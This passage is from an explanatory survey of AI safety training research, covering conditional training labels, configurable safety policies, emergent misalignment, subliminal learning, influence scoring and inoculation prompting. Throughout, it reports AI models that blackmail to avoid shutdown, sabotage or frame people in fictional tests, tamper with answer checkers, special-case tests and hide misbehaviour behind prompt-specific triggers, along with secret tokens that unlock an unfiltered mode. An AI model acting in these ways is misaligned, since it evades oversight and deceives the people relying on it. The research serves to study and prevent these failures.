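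## Training a model to follow labels and settings

A developer can label objectionable text in the corpus instead of removing it. The model learns what such text is like and which label it comes with, and the developer then has the model write under a different label. Early versions used a single word or code as the label. In recent fine-tuning methods, the label can be a written policy, which a company can change from one customer to the next without retraining the model.

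### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a control code, usually the name of its source. An ordinary language model learns the probability of a text $x$. CTRL learned the probability of a text given its code $c$:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the code for product reviews. The codes were easy to produce because developers usually know where they got a document.

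A source label can also make a model's output less toxic. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents with their web addresses in front. Starting the model's text with the address of English Wikipedia reduced toxicity in these models and, to a lesser extent, in a model trained without addresses.

### Good and bad segments

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, replaced the source with a judgement of quality. Their method, conditional training, splits each document into segments $x_i$, which are sentences or lines of code. An automatic scorer gives each segment a reward $R(x_i)$, and the software puts a label $c_i$ in front of it:

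$$c_i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x_i) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model then trains on the labelled text with the usual loss. When the model is in use, the developer starts its text with the "good" label and prevents it from producing the "bad" label.

Suppose one in five replies on a forum is an insult. A model trained on these replies without labels learns to give insults a probability of 0.2. If an accurate label of "good" or "bad" comes before each reply, the probability should be close to 0 after "good" and much higher after "bad". The model still learns grammar and facts from all the replies.

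The researchers tested the method on three problems: toxic language, personal information such as names and email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They counted a segment as bad if it contained even one detected name or style error, or if its probability of being toxic was above about 0.06%.

They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and compared conditional training with four alternatives. Filtering dropped low-scoring documents and repeated the rest. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the tokens in bad segments. The other two methods gave more weight to segments with higher rewards.

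Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score the most, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and also did best on personal information. Filtering came second on both. Filtering did best on code style, but on personal information and code style it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity, and the two weighting methods helped little with any of the problems.

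On some tests of general ability, conditional training had little or no lead over filtering. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models scored an average of 72.1 with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with conditional training and 71.0 with filtering. On programming problems, filtering was the only one of the five methods to match ordinary pretraining when the models had 100 attempts. The scorers that labelled the training data also graded the output, so the models may have learned partly to avoid whatever those scorers detect.

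### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak's team also took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and applied the same methods to the remaining data. Models trained conditionally from the start produced 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters. The best models switched at 50% produced 1.8, and the best switched at 90% produced 2.3.

Introducing new labels late made models worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. Even so, that run was a tenth of all training, far more than most developers use for fine-tuning, so the comparison gave late training a fairly good chance. The result also agrees with the later finding by Sam and colleagues that methods using harm labels work best when the labels are present from the start. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google put control labels on a fraction of the pretraining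 data for PaLM 2, a much larger model, with good results for toxicity.

### Labels in plain words

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) wrote each label as a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled only text that a classifier rated as clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and left about 65% of the samples unlabelled. Their models had up to 1.3 billion parameters.

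The test measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Compared with ordinary pretraining, filtering reduced this rate by 17%. Training with written labels reduced it by 61% when the researchers also put the non-toxic label before the test prompts, but by only about 7% when they didn't. The training therefore made the model easy to steer but did little to change how it wrote by default, so most of the benefit is lost if a developer forgets the label or a user removes it.

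Maini and colleagues used their harmfulness label differently. They scattered a special marker through unsafe pretraining text, inserting it at 5% of positions. When the model writes, the software considers several continuations and avoids those after which the model is likely to predict the marker. This method doesn't require asking the model for good text.

### A penalty in place of a label

Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, put the restriction in the loss. A checker $C(x, y)$ returns 1 if the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The allowed set $Q$ contains every output distribution whose answers pass often enough:

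$$Q = \{\, q : \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}[C(x,y)] \ge \delta \ \text{ for every } x \,\}$$

Fine-tuning then minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the distance between the model $p_\theta$ and the nearest member of that set:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers set $\delta$ to 1, so every answer had to pass.

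In that case, the nearest allowed distribution comes from multiplying the model's probability for each possible next word by the chance that the finished answer will be acceptable if that word is chosen. The products are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and they lead to acceptable answers 10% and 90% of the time. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the target probabilities are about 0.14 and 0.86. A smaller model estimates the chance of an acceptable answer, and the researchers update that model as the main model changes.

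They fine-tuned Llama-7B on a mix of toxic text and Wikipedia articles. On the Wikipedia articles, the penalty instead kept the model's predictions close to its original ones.

| Method | Toxic output | MMLU | Common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% | 35.1% | 75.6% |
| Filtering the fine-tuning data | 21.9% | 34.6% | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6% | 73.2% |
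| Penalty | 14.2% | 33.9% | 73.6% |

Filtering barely helped, presumably because the model had already learned toxic language in pretraining. The penalty did slightly better than reinforcement learning on every measure, although the same classifier was used for training and grading. The restriction is fixed once training ends, so this method gives control to the developer but not to whoever deploys the model.

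### Written settings chosen at use

Customers often want different restrictions. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game studio that allows blood and dead bodies in its stories but no severed limbs. The researchers trained a model to follow such a policy when it appears in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before the user's messages.

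The researchers sorted risky requests into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A setting can allow any of the 256 possible combinations of these categories, and ten templates turned the combinations into 2,560 written settings. The researchers paired each training request with four settings, some that allowed what it asked for and some that didn't. GPT-4o and a copy of it with most refusals trained away wrote candidate answers. An answer received a small error score for including an allowed risk, a larger one for failing to address the request, and the largest for including a forbidden risk. The model trained on the better answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Because the right answer to a request changed with the setting, the model could not do well by ignoring the setting.

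To measure compliance, a judge gives each answer a helpfulness score $h_i$ between 0 and 1, and a safety score $s_i$ of 1 if it respects the setting or −1 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average product:

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i s_i$$

A refusal counts as unhelpful, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 requests under eight settings. Three of the settings involved weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the researchers had left out of the training categories.

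| Method | Score, seen settings | Helpful but unsafe | Score, unseen settings | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting in the prompt, no training | 0.182 | 2.0% | 0.091 | 2.9% |
| Same, with five solved examples | 0.217 | 1.8% | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| Trained on better answers only | 0.238 | 17.2% | 0.189 | 15.8% |
| Full training | 0.408 | 5.2% | 0.293 | 8.0% |

Both the trained and untrained models scored lower on unseen settings, so those requests were probably harder. The trained model's lead over prompting with five examples shrank only from 0.191 to 0.152, so most of what it learned carried over to new categories. But it had a higher rate of violations than the untrained model, which mostly avoided them by refusing.

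Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it controllable. The GPT-4o copy without refusals gave helpful answers that violated the setting 24% of the time on seen settings and 29% on unseen ones.

The researchers also had specialists write five realistic settings and 200 requests independently of the training data. A human judge found that 77% of the trained model's answers were helpful and followed the rules, while 8% were helpful but broke them. Requests that mixed allowed and forbidden content were especially difficult. An 8% rate of such violations might be tolerable when a game studio is drafting material, but not when the rules forbid instructions for making weapons.

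### Fixed rules under adjustable ones

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Chinese company Qiyuan Tech, describes PACT, an 8-billion-parameter model intended to combine adjustable settings with rules that no customer can change. PACT is trained to check each request against a fixed global policy, which covers subjects such as child abuse, terrorism and biological weapons. If the request passes, the model classifies it under the customer's policy and then complies, redirects the user to something constructive, or refuses.

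The team tested PACT on 5,361 requests in five risk categories absent from its training data, with a setting that randomly told it to comply or redirect. Its average CoSA-Score was 0.557, against 0.425 for the next-best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A version trained without the written classification step scored 0.234.

PACT's average on unseen settings combines a high score for following permissions with a low score for redirecting requests. When the setting allowed the content, PACT scored 0.885 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.541. When the setting called for redirection, PACT scored 0.228, the lowest of the five systems tested, and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.309. PACT's advantage on unseen settings thus came entirely from following permissions. Among requests that triggered the global policy, 99.4% of answers were safe on the team's own test, but only 83% were safe on a small group of requests from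 Zhang's human-written benchmark.

Other recent work moves the setting out of the prompt. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the setting to the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. For each training conversation, the researchers create one setting that the conversation satisfies and one that it violates, so the scorer has to take the setting into account. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a second network to generate a LoRA adapter for whichever safety policies a customer selects, which avoids training a separate model for every combination. When the researchers switched policies off, the model reasoned about them less and its overall safety score fell. This is some evidence that the switches work, but weaker evidence than measuring how often the model follows each policy.

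### What remains available

These methods leave the unwanted ability in the model. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained conditionally still acquires harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak might elicit. The "bad" label could even make the knowledge easier to request, since anyone who downloads such a model can type the label.

Korbak's team found some support for the objection when they used another language model to search for prompts that made their models misbehave. After ten rounds, the worst prompt for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, while the worst for the conditionally trained model produced 0.16. But the conditionally trained model did worse on personal information. Its worst prompt, a list of email addresses, led it to write 58 such items per 1,000 characters, compared with 36 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. The detector also counts invented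 addresses, so these were not necessarily real people's details. The models' scores were still getting worse when the search ended.

Some developers keep the unwanted behaviour on purpose. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, trained a model with a constructive mode, a refusing mode and an unfiltered mode for internal safety testing. Random strings, which the company keeps secret, select the mode when placed in the system prompt. They distinguish this from a "sleeper agent", a model with harmful behaviour hidden behind a covert trigger, because their strings are meant for secure, audited use. But that difference depends on who holds the strings, and leaked weights would still contain the unfiltered mode.

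Zhang's team proposes that the provider review each customer's setting and then offer a version of the model with that setting locked in, so that end users never get direct access to the controllable model. This is sensible for a hosted model, but it can't protect a downloaded one, because its user writes the system prompt.

Defenders of labelling reply that a model has to recognise bad text to avoid it. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on comments with toxicity ratings to test whether a model can do both. In the table, a detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

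| Fine-tuning | Toxicity of output | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| Comments and ratings | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| Comments and ratings, with penalty | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| Ratings only | 0.314 | 0.972 |

With the penalty, the model became better at detecting toxic text and also wrote less of it. Prabhumoye and colleagues likewise found that their labelled models were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting offensive language. These results show that a model can be good at recognising toxic text and still avoid writing it, but not that the first causes the second. The model in the last row of the table read the comments but trained only on predicting their ratings. It became the best detector without becoming more toxic, which suggests that a model can learn to judge toxic text without being trained to write it.

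The case for labelling unwanted data instead of removing it is much stronger for conduct than for dangerous knowledge. A chatbot trained on insults may be better at recognising and avoiding them, and the harm is limited if someone gets it to produce one. A model that has learned a weapons protocol under a "bad" label has still learned it, and one successful jailbreak could be enough to extract it. Labels therefore seem best suited to behaviour that a developer can tolerate occasionally, with filtering or removable modules for the rest.

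## Selecting fine-tuning examples, and the traits that selection misses

Fine-tuning data is easier to check than a pretraining corpus, because the dataset is often small enough for people or a capable model to review every example. But a model can learn things from an example that a reviewer wouldn't notice. A few thousand examples of one bad habit can change how a model behaves generally, and models pick up some traits from examples that contain nothing objectionable.

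### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models to answer Python programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in conversations unrelated to programming, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming.

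The team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset caused broad misbehaviour on the team's tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model has no reason to infer malice from insecure code if the user wanted it. The same answers had different effects after different requests, so a reviewer can't tell whether an example is harmful by reading the answer alone.

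Because of emergent misalignment, the choice of fine-tuning data can affect safety even when the task looks harmless. A company that checks only whether its programming examples run could easily let security flaws through, and few developers would think to test a model's medical advice after a programming update. Even rare bad examples can have an effect. Wang (2026) studied reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) in an environment called Countdown-Code, where models can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples showed tampering.

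### Adding good examples to the bad

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a large number of good examples can outweigh a few bad ones that slip through selection. They used a dataset of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea.

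None of the models gave a misaligned answer to the ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, the GPT-4o model trained with 20% fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. On a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, the rate was 4.3%. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour appears only when a prompt resembles the bad part of the training data. The same model scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so that test did not detect the problem either.

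The effect was larger with insecure code, which the team mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions as usual and then again with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Ordinary prompt | Code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
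| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, reducing the insecure code from 90% of the mixture to 20% hardly changed its average misalignment, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. Results also differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On a question about what the model would wish for, GPT-4o was more often misaligned at some intermediate proportions of insecure code than at higher ones, and repeated training runs confirmed that this wasn't noise.

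The fine-tuning loss may explain why dilution works so poorly. If requests for code always have bad answers in the data and ordinary questions always have good ones, a model can reach a low loss by behaving badly only after prompts that look like requests for code. The format then acts much like the "bad" label in conditional training, except that nobody chose it as a label and the developer may not know that it acts as one.

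Dubiński's team also tried adding good examples later, as a developer might after discovering the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but 0.41% of its answers to the code-like prompt were misaligned, or about ten in 2,400, compared with none for the original GPT-4o.

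Good examples therefore seem to work much better after the bad ones than alongside them, although the team didn't design the experiments to compare the two. The remaining risk is hard to judge from a rate of 0.41%, because the researchers knew what the bad data looked like and could write a prompt to match. A developer who doesn't know which examples are bad would have to guess, and some other prompt might produce a higher rate. (Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden triggers after inoculation prompting.)

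### Traits in lists of numbers

Removing bad examples would be better than diluting them, but it requires a way to recognise them. In 2025, Cloud and other researchers reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that show no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

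The number lists carry a trait only if teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model instructed to love cats named cats 1.2% of the time, versus 2.0% for the original Qwen. According to the paper, the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce that shift. The traits that passed to students were mostly those that researchers could also bring out by adding the teacher's shift directly to the model's activations, which supports this explanation. A model with different weights presumably represents cats differently, so the same numbers wouldn't make it favour cats.

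Companies often generate fine-tuning data with their own models, so the teacher and student often share a base model. But Nief's results suggest that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when the team updated all of the student's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter, and with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate ranks. It also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

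| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen" | "You are ChatGPT" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The third and fourth rows come from the same students. At rank 8, they named wolves almost every time under the prompt they had trained with and almost never under the other prompt. As with conditional misalignment, a developer who tests under a different prompt could miss the trait. When the researchers switched off a student's adapter only at the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that the trait had become tied to that word.

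Nief and colleagues may overstate their case when they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. Cloud's team found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Many developers use LoRA, so even an artefact of LoRA could affect them.

Later experiments found the effect in more realistic data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new kinds of fine-tuning task. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was on unrelated subjects, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the teacher's preference. Someone checking the text for praise of dolphins would therefore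 have missed the effect.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trait passing through scores instead of text. A judge model with a preference scored the student's answers, and the student picked up the preference from the scores. The transfer occurred for some combinations of traits and students but not others. A student may also acquire a slightly different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 favourite colours, found that a student's shift towards another colour could exceed its shift towards the teacher's favourite. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known traits might therefore conclude too early that nothing was transferred.

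The need for a shared base model is also less certain for ordinary text than for numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a report of traits passing between models with different architectures through natural language. But hints are harder to rule out in a paragraph than in a list of numbers, so this is weaker evidence of a hidden signal.

If readers can't find the trait in the examples, developers can examine the model that wrote them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends recording where synthetic data came from and testing the source model for unwanted traits. Researchers have also found ways to block the transfer during training. According to Nief and colleagues, one group eliminated it by masking the loss on tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differ. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports that its method, STIFLE, identifies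 and prevents the transfer without harming task performance. Most of these experiments used harmless preferences in small models, so how well the defences would work against a more dangerous trait is unclear.

### Correct answers that taught cheating

Another way to select examples is to keep only those with the right outcome. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a forum post, describes a case in which this increased cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and tests for its code. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing an exception for that test. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if this required such an exception, and the model wrote one in 28% of its answers.

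The researchers then collected up to ten answers per problem and kept only honest solutions. A language model did the first check, and the researchers removed by hand two or three special cases it had missed, which left 146 examples. They deleted the system prompt that had encouraged cheating, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples.

The resulting model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the same examples reduced cheating. The difference probably comes from the reasoning that preceded the code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages and said it intended to pass them in 32%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered a workaround, then wrote the correct function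 anyway. The fine-tuning loss covers the reasoning as well as the code, so training made this kind of reasoning more likely even when nobody encouraged it.

Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o, a different model. The examples reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, but training with the system prompt reduced it more. A plausible explanation is that the honest solutions discourage cheating while the reasoning encourages it, and the net effect depends on how much the model already cheats.

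The evidence comes from one small dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Several commenters on the post asked for a version of the experiment that trains on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect. Another asked whether it matters if the model explicitly rejects cheating. That question is relevant to the experiments by Tice and colleagues, in which stories about an AI considering and rejecting a harmful option improved behaviour. Examples in which a model rejects cheating for a stated reason may have a quite different effect from examples in which it plans to pass the tests and happens to write honest code.

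### Scoring examples by their effect

All of these failures come from judging examples by how they look or how they end. Influence estimates judge them by what training on them would do to the model. A developer could measure this exactly by retraining the model without each example in turn, but that would take thousands of training runs, so researchers approximate it from gradients. Let $\phi(\theta)$ measure how strongly a model with parameters $\theta$ shows the unwanted behaviour. The influence of a training example $z$ with loss $\ell$ is then approximately

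$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta\, \phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

Giving $z$ slightly more weight in training would move the parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta)$. The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the whole dataset, and its inverse shrinks the move in directions where that loss would rise steeply. If the move would increase the unwanted behaviour, the score is positive and the example is a candidate for removal.

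The usual choice for $\phi$ is based on the model's loss on one sample answer, and this can pick out the wrong examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the case of a fine-tuned model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Standard influence scores pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. The researchers instead set

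$$\phi_v(\theta) = v \cdot a_\theta(x)$$

where $a_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal activity on a test input $x$ and $v$ is a direction in that activity associated with a trait such as "evil". The highest-scoring examples then concerned slavery, criminality and conspiracy theories.

To test whether the scores were predictive, the team used four datasets in which half of the examples were bad: harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B again. This substantially reduced the models' trait scores in every setting. The method also separated good from bad examples better than standard influence scores did. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on all the data. With insecure code, the evil score was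 about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected subset.

Gradients are slow to compute. Scoring 1,000 examples took Kowal's team about 20 minutes, not counting the preparation of $H$. Data screening with persona vectors, which compares the model's activity on each example directly with $v$, took one to two and a half minutes. The fastest version worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, because wrong sums show little sign of evil and the method ignores how training on them changes the model.

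The fastest version did best on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning the base model of Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. That is a good result for very little work, but the problem was mild, and volunteers' insults are probably easier to spot than insecure code.

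*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that influence scores can identify examples that raise or lower misalignment. The most influential examples differed from model to model, so a developer would probably have to rescore the data for each new model. The researchers couldn't identify what makes an example influential. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

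These experiments show that developers can find harmful examples without knowing what they look like, if they can specify the behaviour to look for. Conditional misalignment makes this harder, because $\phi$ depends on the test inputs. In the fish experiment, a measure based on ordinary questions would have shown no misbehaviour to trace back to the recipes.

### Examples that give reasons

Developers can also choose data to teach good conduct, and here too the obvious examples aren't always the best ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with misconduct by its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, Claude handles a company's email, learns that it is about to be shut down, and discovers that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail. Two related tests gave it the chance to sabotage research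 or frame someone for a crime.

The team thinks the main cause was that the safety training consisted mostly of conversations and included almost no cases in which the model acts through tools. They first tried to fill this gap with thousands of invented cases similar to the tests, using only examples in which the AI behaved well. They then generated similar cases with extra instructions in the system prompt about ethics, openness and respect for rules, and removed the instructions before training. In a third dataset, the users rather than the AI faced dilemmas, such as whether to break a rule for a good purpose. They asked for advice, and the AI gave careful answers in line with the "constitution", the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions for Claude Sonnet 4 on the three tests.

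| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good outcomes only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, ethical instructions removed | about 29 million | 3% |
| Same method, more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison, because the AI faces the same kind of dilemma and chooses acceptably in both. The better examples also explained the choice in terms of values, while the others often just ignored the temptation. The method closely resembles the cheating experiment but has the opposite purpose. In both, an instruction influenced the model's reasoning, which still had an effect after the researchers removed the instruction and kept only good outcomes.

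The advice data matched the best result with 28 times fewer tokens, even though its conversations looked nothing like the tests. The model trained on it also generalised better, with the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases reduced misalignment on the tests but not on audits of this kind, so the developer can no longer rely on the tests to detect a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't received that training.

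Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right works better than only demonstrating it. Without the last step in producing the advice, in which a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This supports their conclusion, but the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways. Some of the benefit could also have come through the hidden channel that subliminal learning uses, because Sonnet 4 wrote the data used to train it, so teacher and student shared a base model. Anthropic could test this by training Sonnet 4 on equally good advice written by an unrelated model.

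The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But what the models learned depended partly on context. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the documents also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The researchers say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

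### How far the lessons carry over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic account from inside the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the concern extends beyond artificial tests.

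The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov's team also found that the most direct form of training generalised poorly, and their successes were on three fictional tests and an automated audit. A method can generalise from advice to blackmail but not to a long hacking task. Baines and colleagues' experiment with ships' crews similarly found that a few contradictory examples led a model to break rules that it still endorsed in conversation.

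There is newer evidence that some fixes do carry over to new settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks. Their best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

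These problems were well understood and had good tests, which makes them the easiest case for choosing training data. A developer can keep adjusting the examples until a known problem improves, then check the result on a different test. Lindsey's warning matters most for behaviour that nobody has measured, or that appears only in situations the tests leave out.

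## Inoculation prompting: requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

Selecting examples doesn't help much when the same answers teach both a useful skill and a bad habit, because discarding them also loses the skill. With inoculation prompting, developers keep the answers but add an instruction to the fine-tuning prompts that tells the model to show the unwanted trait. They leave that instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at about the same time, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*.

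### Capital letters without the Spanish

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a dataset in which two traits always occur together. They took short school mathematics problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping the mathematics correct. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, it also used Spanish and capital letters in conversations unrelated to mathematics.

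The team then added one sentence to the system prompt of every training example, "You always speak in Spanish", and left the answers unchanged. After fine-tuning, they removed the sentence and tested the model on ordinary conversations. It almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the team requested capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalization.

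The method also works when the two traits are in separate examples. After training on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the team added the sentence about Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its tendency to write in capitals, even though the inoculation prompt hadn't mentioned capitals. The same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did not have this side effect.

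### Why a request leaves less to learn

The fine-tuning loss suggests an explanation. Suppose a model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, so the loss on that word is 4.6. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1. The push that training gives the model shrinks too. A network turns a raw score $s$ for each possible token into a probability $p$, and for the correct token the slope of the loss is

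$$\frac{\partial (-\log p)}{\partial s} = p - 1$$

This is −0.99 without the instruction and −0.1 with it, so with the instruction each example pushes the model towards Spanish about a tenth as hard. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those from the examples.

The numbers are only an illustration, but Tan and colleagues saw the expected pattern when they tracked Qwen2.5-7B during training. They measured the probability the model assigned, given a neutral prompt, to ten short replies that each showed only one of the two traits. When Spanish was inoculated, English replies in capitals soon became highly probable, while the probability of Spanish replies in normal lettering stopped rising early on.

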